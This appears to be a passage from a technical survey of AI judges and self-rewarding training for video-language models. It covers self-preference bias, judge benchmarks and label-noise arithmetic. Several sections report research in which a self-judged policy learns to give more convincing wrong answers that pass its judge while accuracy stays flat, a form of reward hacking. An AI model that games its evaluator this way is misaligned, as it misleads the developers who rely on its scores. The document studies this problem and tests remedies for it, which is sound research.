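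Small models may appear more biased partly because they are worse at judging answers. If the majority preferred the 0.5B model's answers 8% of the time, a judge that chose at random would pick them 50% of the time and show a "bias" of 42 points without favouring any model.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used only pairs of answers that two strong models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers, and 3 showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers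 most, by 23.

Being large did not protect a model from favouring its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, had the second-largest bias, while a 3B Llama model had almost none. However, the Llama model almost never picked the same answer when the answers were shown in both orders, so it could hardly have shown a preference for anyone's answers.

Several remedies reduce self-preference bias. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the bias of an 8B Llama model from 18.7 points to 7.2. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer on each of five criteria and took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five models, using weights fitted to human ratings. This lowered the measured bias to 0.15, from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, with little change in agreement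 with human ratings.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the bias by fine-tuning a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data. This may not be worthwhile when shared errors are a concern, because models trained on the same data are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Why favouritism mostly cancels in a self-judged pair

Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality, Q, plus a bias, b. The probability that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

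σ(Q₁ − Q₂ + b₁ − b₂)

They assume that the judge adds a bonus only to its own answers. If another model wrote answer 2, then b₂ is 0 and b₁ counts in full. If the judge wrote both answers, both get the bonus, which cancels in the subtraction.

The chocolate-box and money-stacking answers had qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose the judge adds 0.8 to the score of any answer it wrote. If it wrote both, the scores are 1.6 and 1.1. The gap is still 0.5, so the judge still prefers the correct answer with a probability of 62%. If it wrote only the money-stacking answer, the scores are 0.8 and 1.1, and it prefers the wrong answer with a probability of 57%.

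Self-preference bias should therefore have had little effect on the labels in VLM-RLAIF or ISR-DPO, so it can't explain much of Oracle-RLAIF's advantage. If GPT-4o was the better judge, the likelier reasons are that it understood the videos better or made different mistakes.

Self-preference returns when the answers come from different models. If a developer adds a stronger model's answers to the pairs to teach the policy something new, a self-judge would tend to mark those answers down. LLaVA-1.5's scores for its successors suggest that a judge from the same family as the policy might do so too. The same bias can affect testing when a model related to the policy grades it against outside models, as in Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage.

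A judge that scores answers one at a time against a fixed pass mark has a similar problem. Because it doesn't subtract a second answer's score, a bonus for its own answers lets more of them pass, including wrong ones.

The bonuses may differ even between two answers from the same model. Koyama and colleagues suggest that self-preference arises because judges give higher scores to text they would be likely to write. If so, the more typical of the two answers gets the larger bonus. This pulls the judge towards the answer the model usually gives, whether or not it is right, and affects the labels in the same way as shared error.

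### A judge that passes more answers while accuracy stays at 20%

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured shared error while a model trained on its own verdicts. Zhou used GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems with whole-number answers. A program can check these answers exactly, which is rarely possible for open-ended answers about videos.

In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Zhou switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning when it answered. This kept its accuracy at about 20% on problems it can mostly solve with reasoning, so the judge had many wrong answers to catch.

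On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The judge shared its weights with the policy, so training might have made it more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the mistakes had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were also shorter on average after training, so the cause was not the growth in length seen in some other self-trained models.

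Zhou also repeated the training with the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so DPO alone was not the cause.

Other judges fell for many of the same answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
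| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 |

None of the outside judges had any part in the training, yet all of them accepted more wrong answers afterwards, which suggests that using an outside judge does not solve the problem. The increase was much smaller for Llama than for the self-judge, so the choice of judge still matters. When Zhou used Llama's verdicts for training instead, the final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 40 points, compared with 61 for the self-judge on the same 128 problems. But Llama was also the stricter judge from the start.

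Combining judges worked well against self-preference bias but did little against shared errors. When Zhou trained the policy on answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Accuracy didn't rise at all, even though the original judge accepted 96% of right answers and only 65% of wrong ones. If its verdicts were independent, it chose correctly about 93% of the time when exactly one of two answers was right and it accepted only one of them. But few pairs included a right answer. If all the problems were equally hard, about 70% of the training pairs would have contained two wrong answers. From labels on those pairs, the policy can only learn which kinds of mistake the judge accepts.

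Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and the effect appeared in only three runs. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives a limit on the gap between the pass rate and accuracy. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

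pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The limit is nearly true by definition, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it is useful because the measured gap came close to it. With an accuracy of 20.9%, the gap could be at most 79.1 points, and it reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, accuracy started at 76% to 88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy started at 89% and the judge was slightly too strict. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous where the policy is often wrong, which is also where developers most want it to improve.

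The video models in the earlier sections were often wrong. The SFT model behind VLM-RLAIF scored 44.1% on ActivityNet-QA, so a judge that passed or failed each answer could show a gap of up to about 56 points. VLM-RLAIF's judge instead chose between two answers. At 44% accuracy, at least 31% of pairs (0.56²) would contain two wrong answers, assuming the model draws the two answers independently. Some of the labels on those pairs would only reward the more plausible mistake.

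### Making the judge answer first

According to Zhou, seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. When told to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in view throughout.

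Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own answer worked equally well. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. The important step is therefore for the judge to commit to an answer first, and hiding the policy's answer is the strictest way to ensure this.

The hidden-answer method also worked during training. When Zhou used it to label the pairs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Two rounds of these nearly perfect labels prevented the false improvement, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

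The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou shows that if the judge reaches its answer independently, the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate. The judge and the policy were both Qwen3-4B, but the judge solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, against about 20% for the policy. In a separate test, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 points to 23, but increased it for a 1.7B judge from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

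A video self-judge is unlikely to have such an advantage. It can reason for longer than the policy did, but it receives the video through the same encoder. If there are only two possible answers for the kind of lift that the model describes correctly only 30% of the time, a judge that answers the question itself before grading would be wrong 70% of the time. It would accept 70% of the wrong answers and reject 70% of the right ones, which is worse than guessing.

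The remedy also requires answers that can match exactly, which is possible for multiple-choice and some short-answer questions but not for paragraphs describing what happens in a video.

VLM-RLAIF and ISR-DPO already do something similar with their context captions. The model describes the video without seeing the two answers, so the answers can't influence the description. This may be one reason captions improved VLM-RLAIF's scores and ISR-DPO's judge agreed with people more often when it had captions. But a caption may not address the question, and the judge can ignore it.

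### When training changes the judge too

Zhou's frozen judge shows how the answers changed, but in ISR-DPO the judge changes along with the policy, ideally for the better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested a text model as both an answerer and a judge, before and after this kind of training.

Researchers tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. A Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion active parameters wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism. The same model, with its latest weights, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If swapping the order changed its choice, the pair counted as a tie. The judge's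 instructions concerned the quality of the argument, so the winning arguments were not necessarily correct.

The table compares the model's results before and after training, in per cent. The first three rows cover its own answers, and the last two cover its judgments of arguments written by people.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
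| Replies that accept the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5 | 53.4 |
| Pairs of arguments left undecided | 33.5 | 47.3 |
| Agreement with people, on pairs decided both times | 82.4 | 82.2 |

When answering, the model became more consistent but slightly less accurate on the fables, the only test here with an answer key. It also used words such as "must" and "should" much more often. When judging, it became less consistent and left nearly half of all pairs undecided, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the pair. It was as accurate as before on the pairs that it decided both times.

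The same weights became more stable in one role and less stable in the other, which is evidence against the hope that answering and judging improve together. Consistency checks could also mislead a developer, who might see the model change its verdict half as often and reasonably conclude that its moral judgment had improved.

The experiment doesn't show that self-judging caused the decline, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the policy with a fixed judge or an outside one. Rewarding argument quality might lower accuracy whichever model is the judge. They also trained each version only once, though the same pattern appeared in a variant trained on synthetic dilemmas and in another that also trained the model's private reasoning.

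### The case for repeated self-judging

A model may still be a useful judge of its own answers, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems that the policy got wrong. Human raters also preferred Lee and colleagues' self-trained text model to its starting version.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, turn a version of this argument into theorems. In their setting, no judge reads the answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

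r(answer) = log π(answer)

Each round of training therefore makes the model's likely answers even more likely. The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With this reward, that means raising each probability to the power 1 + 1/β before rescaling. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time would give it 94% of the time after one round. A model that gives the wrong answer 70% of the time would give it 84% of the time after one round and 97% after two.

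The theorems describe how reliably this sharpening works when the model learns from a limited number of examples. The first concerns a single round. Fu and colleagues count a question as a failure if the trained model still gives its own most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. They prove that, on some hard problems, the failure rate of any method is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)

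Here n is the number of training examples, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. The term κ₀ measures the starting model's lack of confidence. It is 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over questions. If a model starts with very low confidence, one round may not be enough, however well the developers design it.

The second theorem covers T rounds. It limits the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

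1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The last term contains the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with each round. The rest falls in proportion to 1/√n. Repeated rounds can therefore succeed with a low-confidence starting model when a single round would fail. This is consistent with ISR-DPO's scores, which rise early and then plateau.

The proof makes three assumptions. The set of models that training can reach must include the ideal one for each round. The model's top answer must have a probability of at least c on every question and in every round. Its log-probability must also exceed the runner-up's by at least γ.

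Free-form answers about videos fit these assumptions badly. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. If this is typical of the model's top answers, κ₀ is about 38,000, almost as large as the 40,000 pairs used for VLM-RLAIF's single round. The margin would also be tiny, because changing "a man" to "the man" produces a different answer with nearly the same probability. With c that small and ISR-DPO's 17,000 pairs per round, the limit in the second theorem would exceed 100% unless the margin were large, so it would guarantee nothing. Short or multiple-choice answers would fit the assumptions much better.

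A more basic problem is that Fu and colleagues call the model's own most likely answer "optimal", and their theorems don't require that answer to be correct. A model that became completely confident in the wrong answer would satisfy them. The theorems are therefore consistent with Zhou's results, in which the policy became better at satisfying the judge but no better at maths.

The judges in VLM-RLAIF and ISR-DPO also differ from a reward based only on the policy's own probabilities. They read the video again, with captions, and can choose the answer to which the policy assigns a lower probability. They can therefore correct a mistake that the policy usually makes, which a reward based only on those probabilities can never do. But they can also accept persuasive wrong answers of the kind that Zhou found. The theorems cover neither possibility, so whether a video judge corrects more mistakes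 than it accepts depends on how accurately it judges.

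## VideoRewardBench and VURB: how accurately models judge answers about video

Ahn and colleagues checked ISR-DPO's judge against people on only 100 questions, and they did not check VLM-RLAIF's at all. Two later benchmarks, VideoRewardBench and VURB, measure judge accuracy on a larger scale, using pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Models of about 8 billion parameters, the size of most models in the earlier sections, are only modestly accurate judges on these benchmarks. But both benchmarks use hard pairs, and VURB's scoring rule understates some judges' accuracy.

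### Where VideoRewardBench gets its labels

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from LLaVA-Hound's, contains 1,563 pairs of answers about videos up to ten minutes long. The method for deciding the correct label varied with the question.

In 283 pairs of long descriptions, the better answer is the one chosen by a majority of three people. In 413 pairs of short answers, such as a multiple-choice option or a yes or no, the better answer is the one that matches an answer key, and nobody reviewed the pairs. Another 516 pairs test knowledge or reasoning. A commercial model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired an answer that reached the right result with one that did not. Three people then read the reasoning behind the right result, and the researchers dropped the pair if any reader found a serious flaw. The last 351 pairs concern safety,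 where the better answer avoids giving harmful help. An automatic safety score and a majority of three people had to agree on which answer was better.

The researchers also removed easy questions. Except for the long descriptions and the safety pairs, they dropped every question that a strong model could answer without the video, then every question that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, answered correctly with it. For a yes/no question, the wrong answer in the pair is therefore the one Qwen2-VL-7B gave, so a judge that makes the same mistakes could do worse than guessing. Qwen2-VL-72B, the larger version of the same model, chose correctly on only 38.0% of the short-answer pairs. Shared mistakes could explain this, but a reply with no clear verdict can't match the label either, so some low scores may come from failing to choose.

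### Large and small judges

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Long" and "short" refer to the answers, not the videos. The last column leaves out the safety pairs because they test a judge's preference for refusals more than its understanding of the video.

| Judge | Long | Short | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
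| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.0 | 48.4 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 82.9 | 63.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 72.4 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 88.0 | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.9 | 48.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.2 | 37.5 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 68.6 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 55.6 |
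| LLaVA-Video-7B | 62.5 | 32.4 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 61.3 | 48.6 | 44.9 |

The safety pairs change the ranking considerably. Over all pairs, Gemini, Claude and LLaVA-Critic (an open model trained to judge answers about images) score within a point of one another, but without the safety pairs Gemini leads by more than six points. Excluding those pairs, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL also scores almost nine points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version, though it scores slightly lower over all pairs.

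Judges do best on long descriptions, the kind of answer most like those in VLM-RLAIF. This is also the part of the benchmark where the researchers kept questions that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer. However, they made it harder by discarding the pair of answers people found easiest to tell apart when a question had several usable pairs.

Giving a judge more frames can make it more accurate. LLaVA-Critic-72B's accuracy rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64, so it was using the video and not only the wording of the answers. The two Qwen2.5-VL models gained less.

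Newer models score higher. In *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 averaged 68.2% across the five parts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 67.5%, Qwen3-VL-32B 65.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B 62.0%. The open 8B model thus nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 63.2% in the same tests.

Their results also show that the testing procedure can greatly affect a model's score. R1-Reward, a 7B model trained to reason before it judges, averaged 61.2% in their tests and 38.4% in the original ones. LLaVA-Critic-7B averaged only 14.7% in their tests, compared with 56.9% in the original ones. Because 14.7% is far below what guessing would produce, it suggests that many replies contained no usable verdict. For most of the general-purpose models that appear in both papers, the two scores differ by only about a point.

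### How VURB builds its pairs

VideoRewardBench's answers average about 100 words, but many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VURB to test judges on answers that include such reasoning. It has 2,100 answer pairs, with an average of more than 1,100 words per answer.

The questions come from eight existing video tests and all have known answers. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and two 8B versions of Qwen3VL, wrote reasoning and a final answer for each question. A small language model compared the final answers with the known answers. The researchers dropped questions that all five models got right or all five got wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one of similar length. Three people read the pairs and removed any in which the reasoning did not fit the final answer, which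 cut the set from 2,450 pairs to 2,100.

The label therefore depends on the answer key, and people could only reject it. This makes the label more objective than a preference, but it also means that the better answer always reaches a fully correct conclusion and the worse one reaches a wrong one. VURB has no pairs in which both answers are partly wrong, while VLM-RLAIF's training data has many.

### Why a guessing judge scores 36%, not 50%

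Most judges in VURB evaluate each pair of answers several times, with the order shuffled at random. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in more than half of its judgements, so a 4–4 split counts as wrong.

This lowers the score of a judge that guesses. With two judgements it has to be right both times, which happens in 25% of pairs. For any even number of judgements N, its expected score is

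½ × (1 − C(N, N/2) / 2^N)

where C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to split the judgements evenly. That gives 31% for four judgements, 34% for six and 36% for eight. Wei and colleagues compare all models with a baseline of 50%, but that is correct only for models that give each answer a score of its own, because two such scores are almost never equal.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The three middle columns and the position-bias column, which the next part explains, are for eight judgements.

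| Judge | Two judgements | General | Reasoning | Long videos | Eight judgements | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 20.1 |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 54.2 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct | 39.0 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 31.8 |
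| Flex-Judge | 26.2 | 40.6 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 45.6 |

Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct scores 52.4%, 16 points above the roughly 36% expected from guessing. Flex-Judge, which learned to judge from text alone, does about the same as guessing. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, is the best general-purpose judge in the table, but much stronger models have come out since.

### What repeated judging corrects

Position bias in VURB is the gap between how often a judge picks the answer shown first and how often it picks the one shown second. Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct has a gap of 31.8 points, which means it chose one position about 66% of the time if the figure is pooled over all verdicts. Commercial models have smaller gaps, but none is close to zero.

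Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rises and position bias falls as the number of judgements grows, and they conclude that voting reduces the bias. Some of the improvement comes from the scoring. From two judgements to eight, Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct gained 13.4 points of accuracy and GPT-5.2 gained 10.1, but a judge that guessed at random would gain 11.3 because ties become rarer. The Qwen model's measured bias fell from 37.4 to 31.8 points, although voting cannot change how a model reacts to a single ordering. The bias most likely fell because lopsided splits arise by chance more easily with few judgements.

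VideoRewardBench separately tested majority voting, with the order of the two answers reversed in half the judgements. Using nine votes instead of one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 10.6 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 5.5. For the votes to vary, the judges had to answer with some randomness, which can make a single vote less accurate. At the same level of randomness, LLaVA-Critic-72B's majority verdict never became as accurate as its single verdict without randomness.

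When a model judges its own answers, position bias probably does less harm than its size suggests. Both answers come from the same model, so if their order is random, the better one is equally likely to be first or second, and the bias produces only random errors. But if the judge misreads the video, it may well do so in all eight judgements, and voting would only make the wrong label look more certain.

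### Long videos are not harder to judge

VURB's long-video questions are about recordings that last from tens of minutes to about an hour. Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct scored almost six points higher on them than on general questions, and Seed1.6, a commercial model from ByteDance, scored more than seven points higher. This is surprising, since one would expect the long-video questions to be hardest. VideoRewardBench excludes such long videos and gives no scores by video length.

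GPT-5.2's result is the most surprising. The model received at most 16 frames, about one every four minutes in an hour-long video, yet it was as accurate on long videos as on the others. It may have judged partly by the text, for example by rejecting answers with vague or contradictory reasoning. Wei and colleagues do not report a test in which the judge is given only the answers, so it is unclear how much of any score depends on the video. Unlike the VideoRewardBench group, they also don't describe removing questions that a model can answer without the video.

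### The same 8B model, trained with answer keys

The most useful comparison for self-judging is between Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct and two reward models that Wei and colleagues built from it. They trained the reward models on VUP-35K, a set of 35,000 answer pairs made without human labelling from video questions with known answers. Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct and its reasoning version, Qwen3VL-8B-Thinking, each answered every question four times. A small language model checked these answers against the known ones, and each pair combined a correct answer, marked as better, with an incorrect one. A larger Qwen model removed answers whose reasoning did not support their conclusion.

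VideoDRM is an ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. VideoGRM writes out its reasoning and picks the better answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing correctly. Training for both models also used 210,000 pairs of answers about images, some labeled by AI models, and kept the vision encoder frozen.

| Model | General | Reasoning | Long videos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
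| Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct, as judge | 51.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| VideoDRM, video pairs only | 67.5 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| VideoDRM, all pairs | 65.6 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 |
| VideoGRM, video pairs only | 54.8 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| VideoGRM, all pairs | 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.3 |

VideoDRM scored 11.4 points higher than the model it started from, and 10.1 points higher with the video pairs alone. As with VLM-RLAIF, the same model or a closely related one wrote the answers, and only VideoDRM's labels came from outside. The encoder was frozen, so the gain can't come from better vision. The 8B model must already have had access to information, in the encoded frames or in the text of the answers, that it did not use well when simply asked to judge.

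Part of this gap, however, comes from the rule on ties, which does not lower VideoDRM's score because VideoDRM scores each answer separately. A simple model fitted to Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct's scores suggests that roughly a tenth of its pairs ended 4–4. Half credit for those ties would bring Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct to about 57% and reduce VideoDRM's lead to about six points. VideoDRM leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.9 points, and the same half credit would erase that lead if GPT-5.2 had tied on 2% of pairs.

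The gain also seems to be smaller on pairs made by other people. On VideoRewardBench, VideoDRM averages 63.3% over the five parts and VideoGRM averages 63.9%, while Yang and colleagues measured 62.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B without this training. The two groups may have tested differently, so the exact gain is uncertain. Two of the five models that wrote VURB's answers also wrote the training pairs, so VideoDRM could have learned how those models write when they are wrong. That would help less with answers by other models.

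The trained models also beat the self-judge at choosing among several answers to the same question. Wei and colleagues used questions with both right and wrong sampled answers. On Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about short films, accuracy was 44.7% without selection, 54.8% when VideoGRM chose the best of eight answers and 63.5% when VideoDRM did. The self-judge did worse than either. Video-Holmes also supplied 4,000 of the training pairs, though from different questions. On VideoMME, which supplied none, the trained models were only modestly better than taking the most common answer.

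These results show that training an 8B model on labels from an answer key can make it a better judge than prompting it does. Nobody trained a reward model on the same pairs with labels from Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct, so we don't know whether the model's own labels would have produced a worse one. A reward model can become more accurate than its labels if their errors are mostly random, so one trained on this judge's labels could score above the judge's 52.4%. An answer key also couldn't have labelled the open-ended descriptions that VLM-RLAIF's judge compared.

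### Learning ChatGPT's labels

A reward model trained on AI labels can also score well without becoming a much better judge if the test labels come from the same source. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model, UnifiedReward, to judge both answers and generated pictures. They describe its training data as human preferences, but its 17,000 pairs of answers about video came from LLaVA-Hound, for which ChatGPT had labelled them.

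On test pairs from the same collection, *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UnifiedReward picked the labelled answer 72.6% of the time. UnifiedReward-Think, a later version that reasons first, picked it 81.0% of the time, and GPT-4o 54.7%. Neither version did better than GPT-4o on VideoRewardBench, where UnifiedReward scored 56.6%, UnifiedReward-Think 54.4% and GPT-4o 57.0%.

UnifiedReward was trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scored 55.2%, so the training added little overall. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 67.1% on long descriptions, where people supplied the labels, but fell from 58.6% to 45.3% on reasoning. ChatGPT's labels may have taught the model something real about descriptions that did not carry over to harder questions, though the training data included much besides the pairs ChatGPT labeled.

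### Why these scores are not VLM-RLAIF's judge accuracy

Applying a figure such as Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct's 52.4% to the 40,000 labels behind VLM-RLAIF would be a mistake, and it isn't clear whether the figure would be too high or too low.

The pairs in both benchmarks are harder than a random sample because their builders removed questions that models found easy and, in VURB, matched the answers for length. On an earlier test with only ten video questions, the best judge reached 88.0%. VLM-RLAIF's judge may have done better than these scores suggest, because it labelled every pair its model produced, including easy ones, and could also use written captions. But it was built on a LLaVA model from 2023, a far weaker starting point than Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct, which would lower its accuracy.

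How accurately a model judges also depends on the answers. VLM-RLAIF's pairs were short descriptions written by a weak model, and the two could differ in a simple fact, such as whether a lifter dropped a bar. VURB's judges have to find a mistake in over a thousand words of reasoning written by a strong model.

Tests with less filtering are inconclusive. Yang and colleagues built one from about 94,000 human comparisons of answers by 19 models. The judge must pick people's favourite from four answers, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 50.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B 47.7%, a much smaller gap than one might expect between a leading commercial model and an open 8B one. People's favourite may often be only slightly better than the runner-up, which would limit any judge's score.

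Two results are the closest available comparisons for VLM-RLAIF. On VideoRewardBench's long descriptions, general-purpose open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 52% and 69%. ISR-DPO's judge agreed with people 59% of the time without captions and 75% with them.

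## How judge errors limit the reward model

The closest available accuracy figures for VLM-RLAIF's judge range from 52% to 75%. How much these errors harm a reward model depends on both how many pairs the judge gets wrong and which ones. If the judge is right 70% of the time, a reward model trained on its labels could become almost perfect, or it could stay wrong on a fifth of all pairs however many labels it receives.

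### Errors that fall by chance

Take a clear-cut pair in which answer A is better, and suppose the judge picks A with probability q. Over many such labels, the average Bradley–Terry loss for a score gap of m is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = q, which gives

m = log(q / (1 − q))

The gap shrinks as the judge makes more errors, but stays positive as long as q is above one half. With enough labels, the reward model therefore still ranks the better answer higher, and it can become more accurate than the judge.

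Random errors by the judge increase the number of labels that training needs. For example, training might have to establish whether answers with the right order of events tend to win. Each label counts as +1 if it favours the answer with the right order and −1 if it favours the other. If the judge is right with probability q, random errors multiply the average of these values by 2q − 1, because each wrong label cancels a right one. Dividing by 2q − 1 corrects the average but also magnifies the chance fluctuations. Those fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the judge has to supply about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many labels as a perfect judge would.

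| Judge accuracy, q | Best score gap | Perfect labels that 40,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 25,600 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 10,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 6,400 |
| 0.59 | 0.36 | 1,300 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.524 | 0.10 | 92 |

Improving from 59% to 75%, as ISR-DPO's judge did when given captions, would make each label nearly eight times as valuable. The last row uses Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct's score on VURB, which is pessimistic for the reasons given earlier.

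The same factor appears in a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and the model can't learn anything from the labels.

This arithmetic supports using cheap labels. Ouyang and colleagues' human labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time, and 10,000 of their labels would be worth 4,600 perfect ones. A self-judge that labels 40,000 pairs would provide more than that with an accuracy of only 67%.

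But the calculation makes favourable assumptions. It assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every pair and that its errors are independent. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the correct rule and is trained on enough examples of each kind of distinction to average out the errors. The label count is most accurate for weak patterns, where even perfect labels would be fairly evenly split.

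Experiments with deliberately corrupted text labels broadly fit the theory. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model averaged 84.3% on a standard benchmark when trained on clean labels and 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary. Perhaps three-quarters of the labels in the second case were still correct, since some arbitrary labels are right by chance. With entirely random labels, the model scored 53.2%.

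*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a human preference dataset and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped. The score gaps shrank much sooner. The formula predicts that small gaps halve when 25% of the labels are wrong. The measured gaps halved at about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

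The model trained with 50% of its labels swapped tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. A reward model can therefore favour long answers even if the judge was not biased on length.

### Errors that recur

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes label errors as typically depending on the example rather than occurring at random, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

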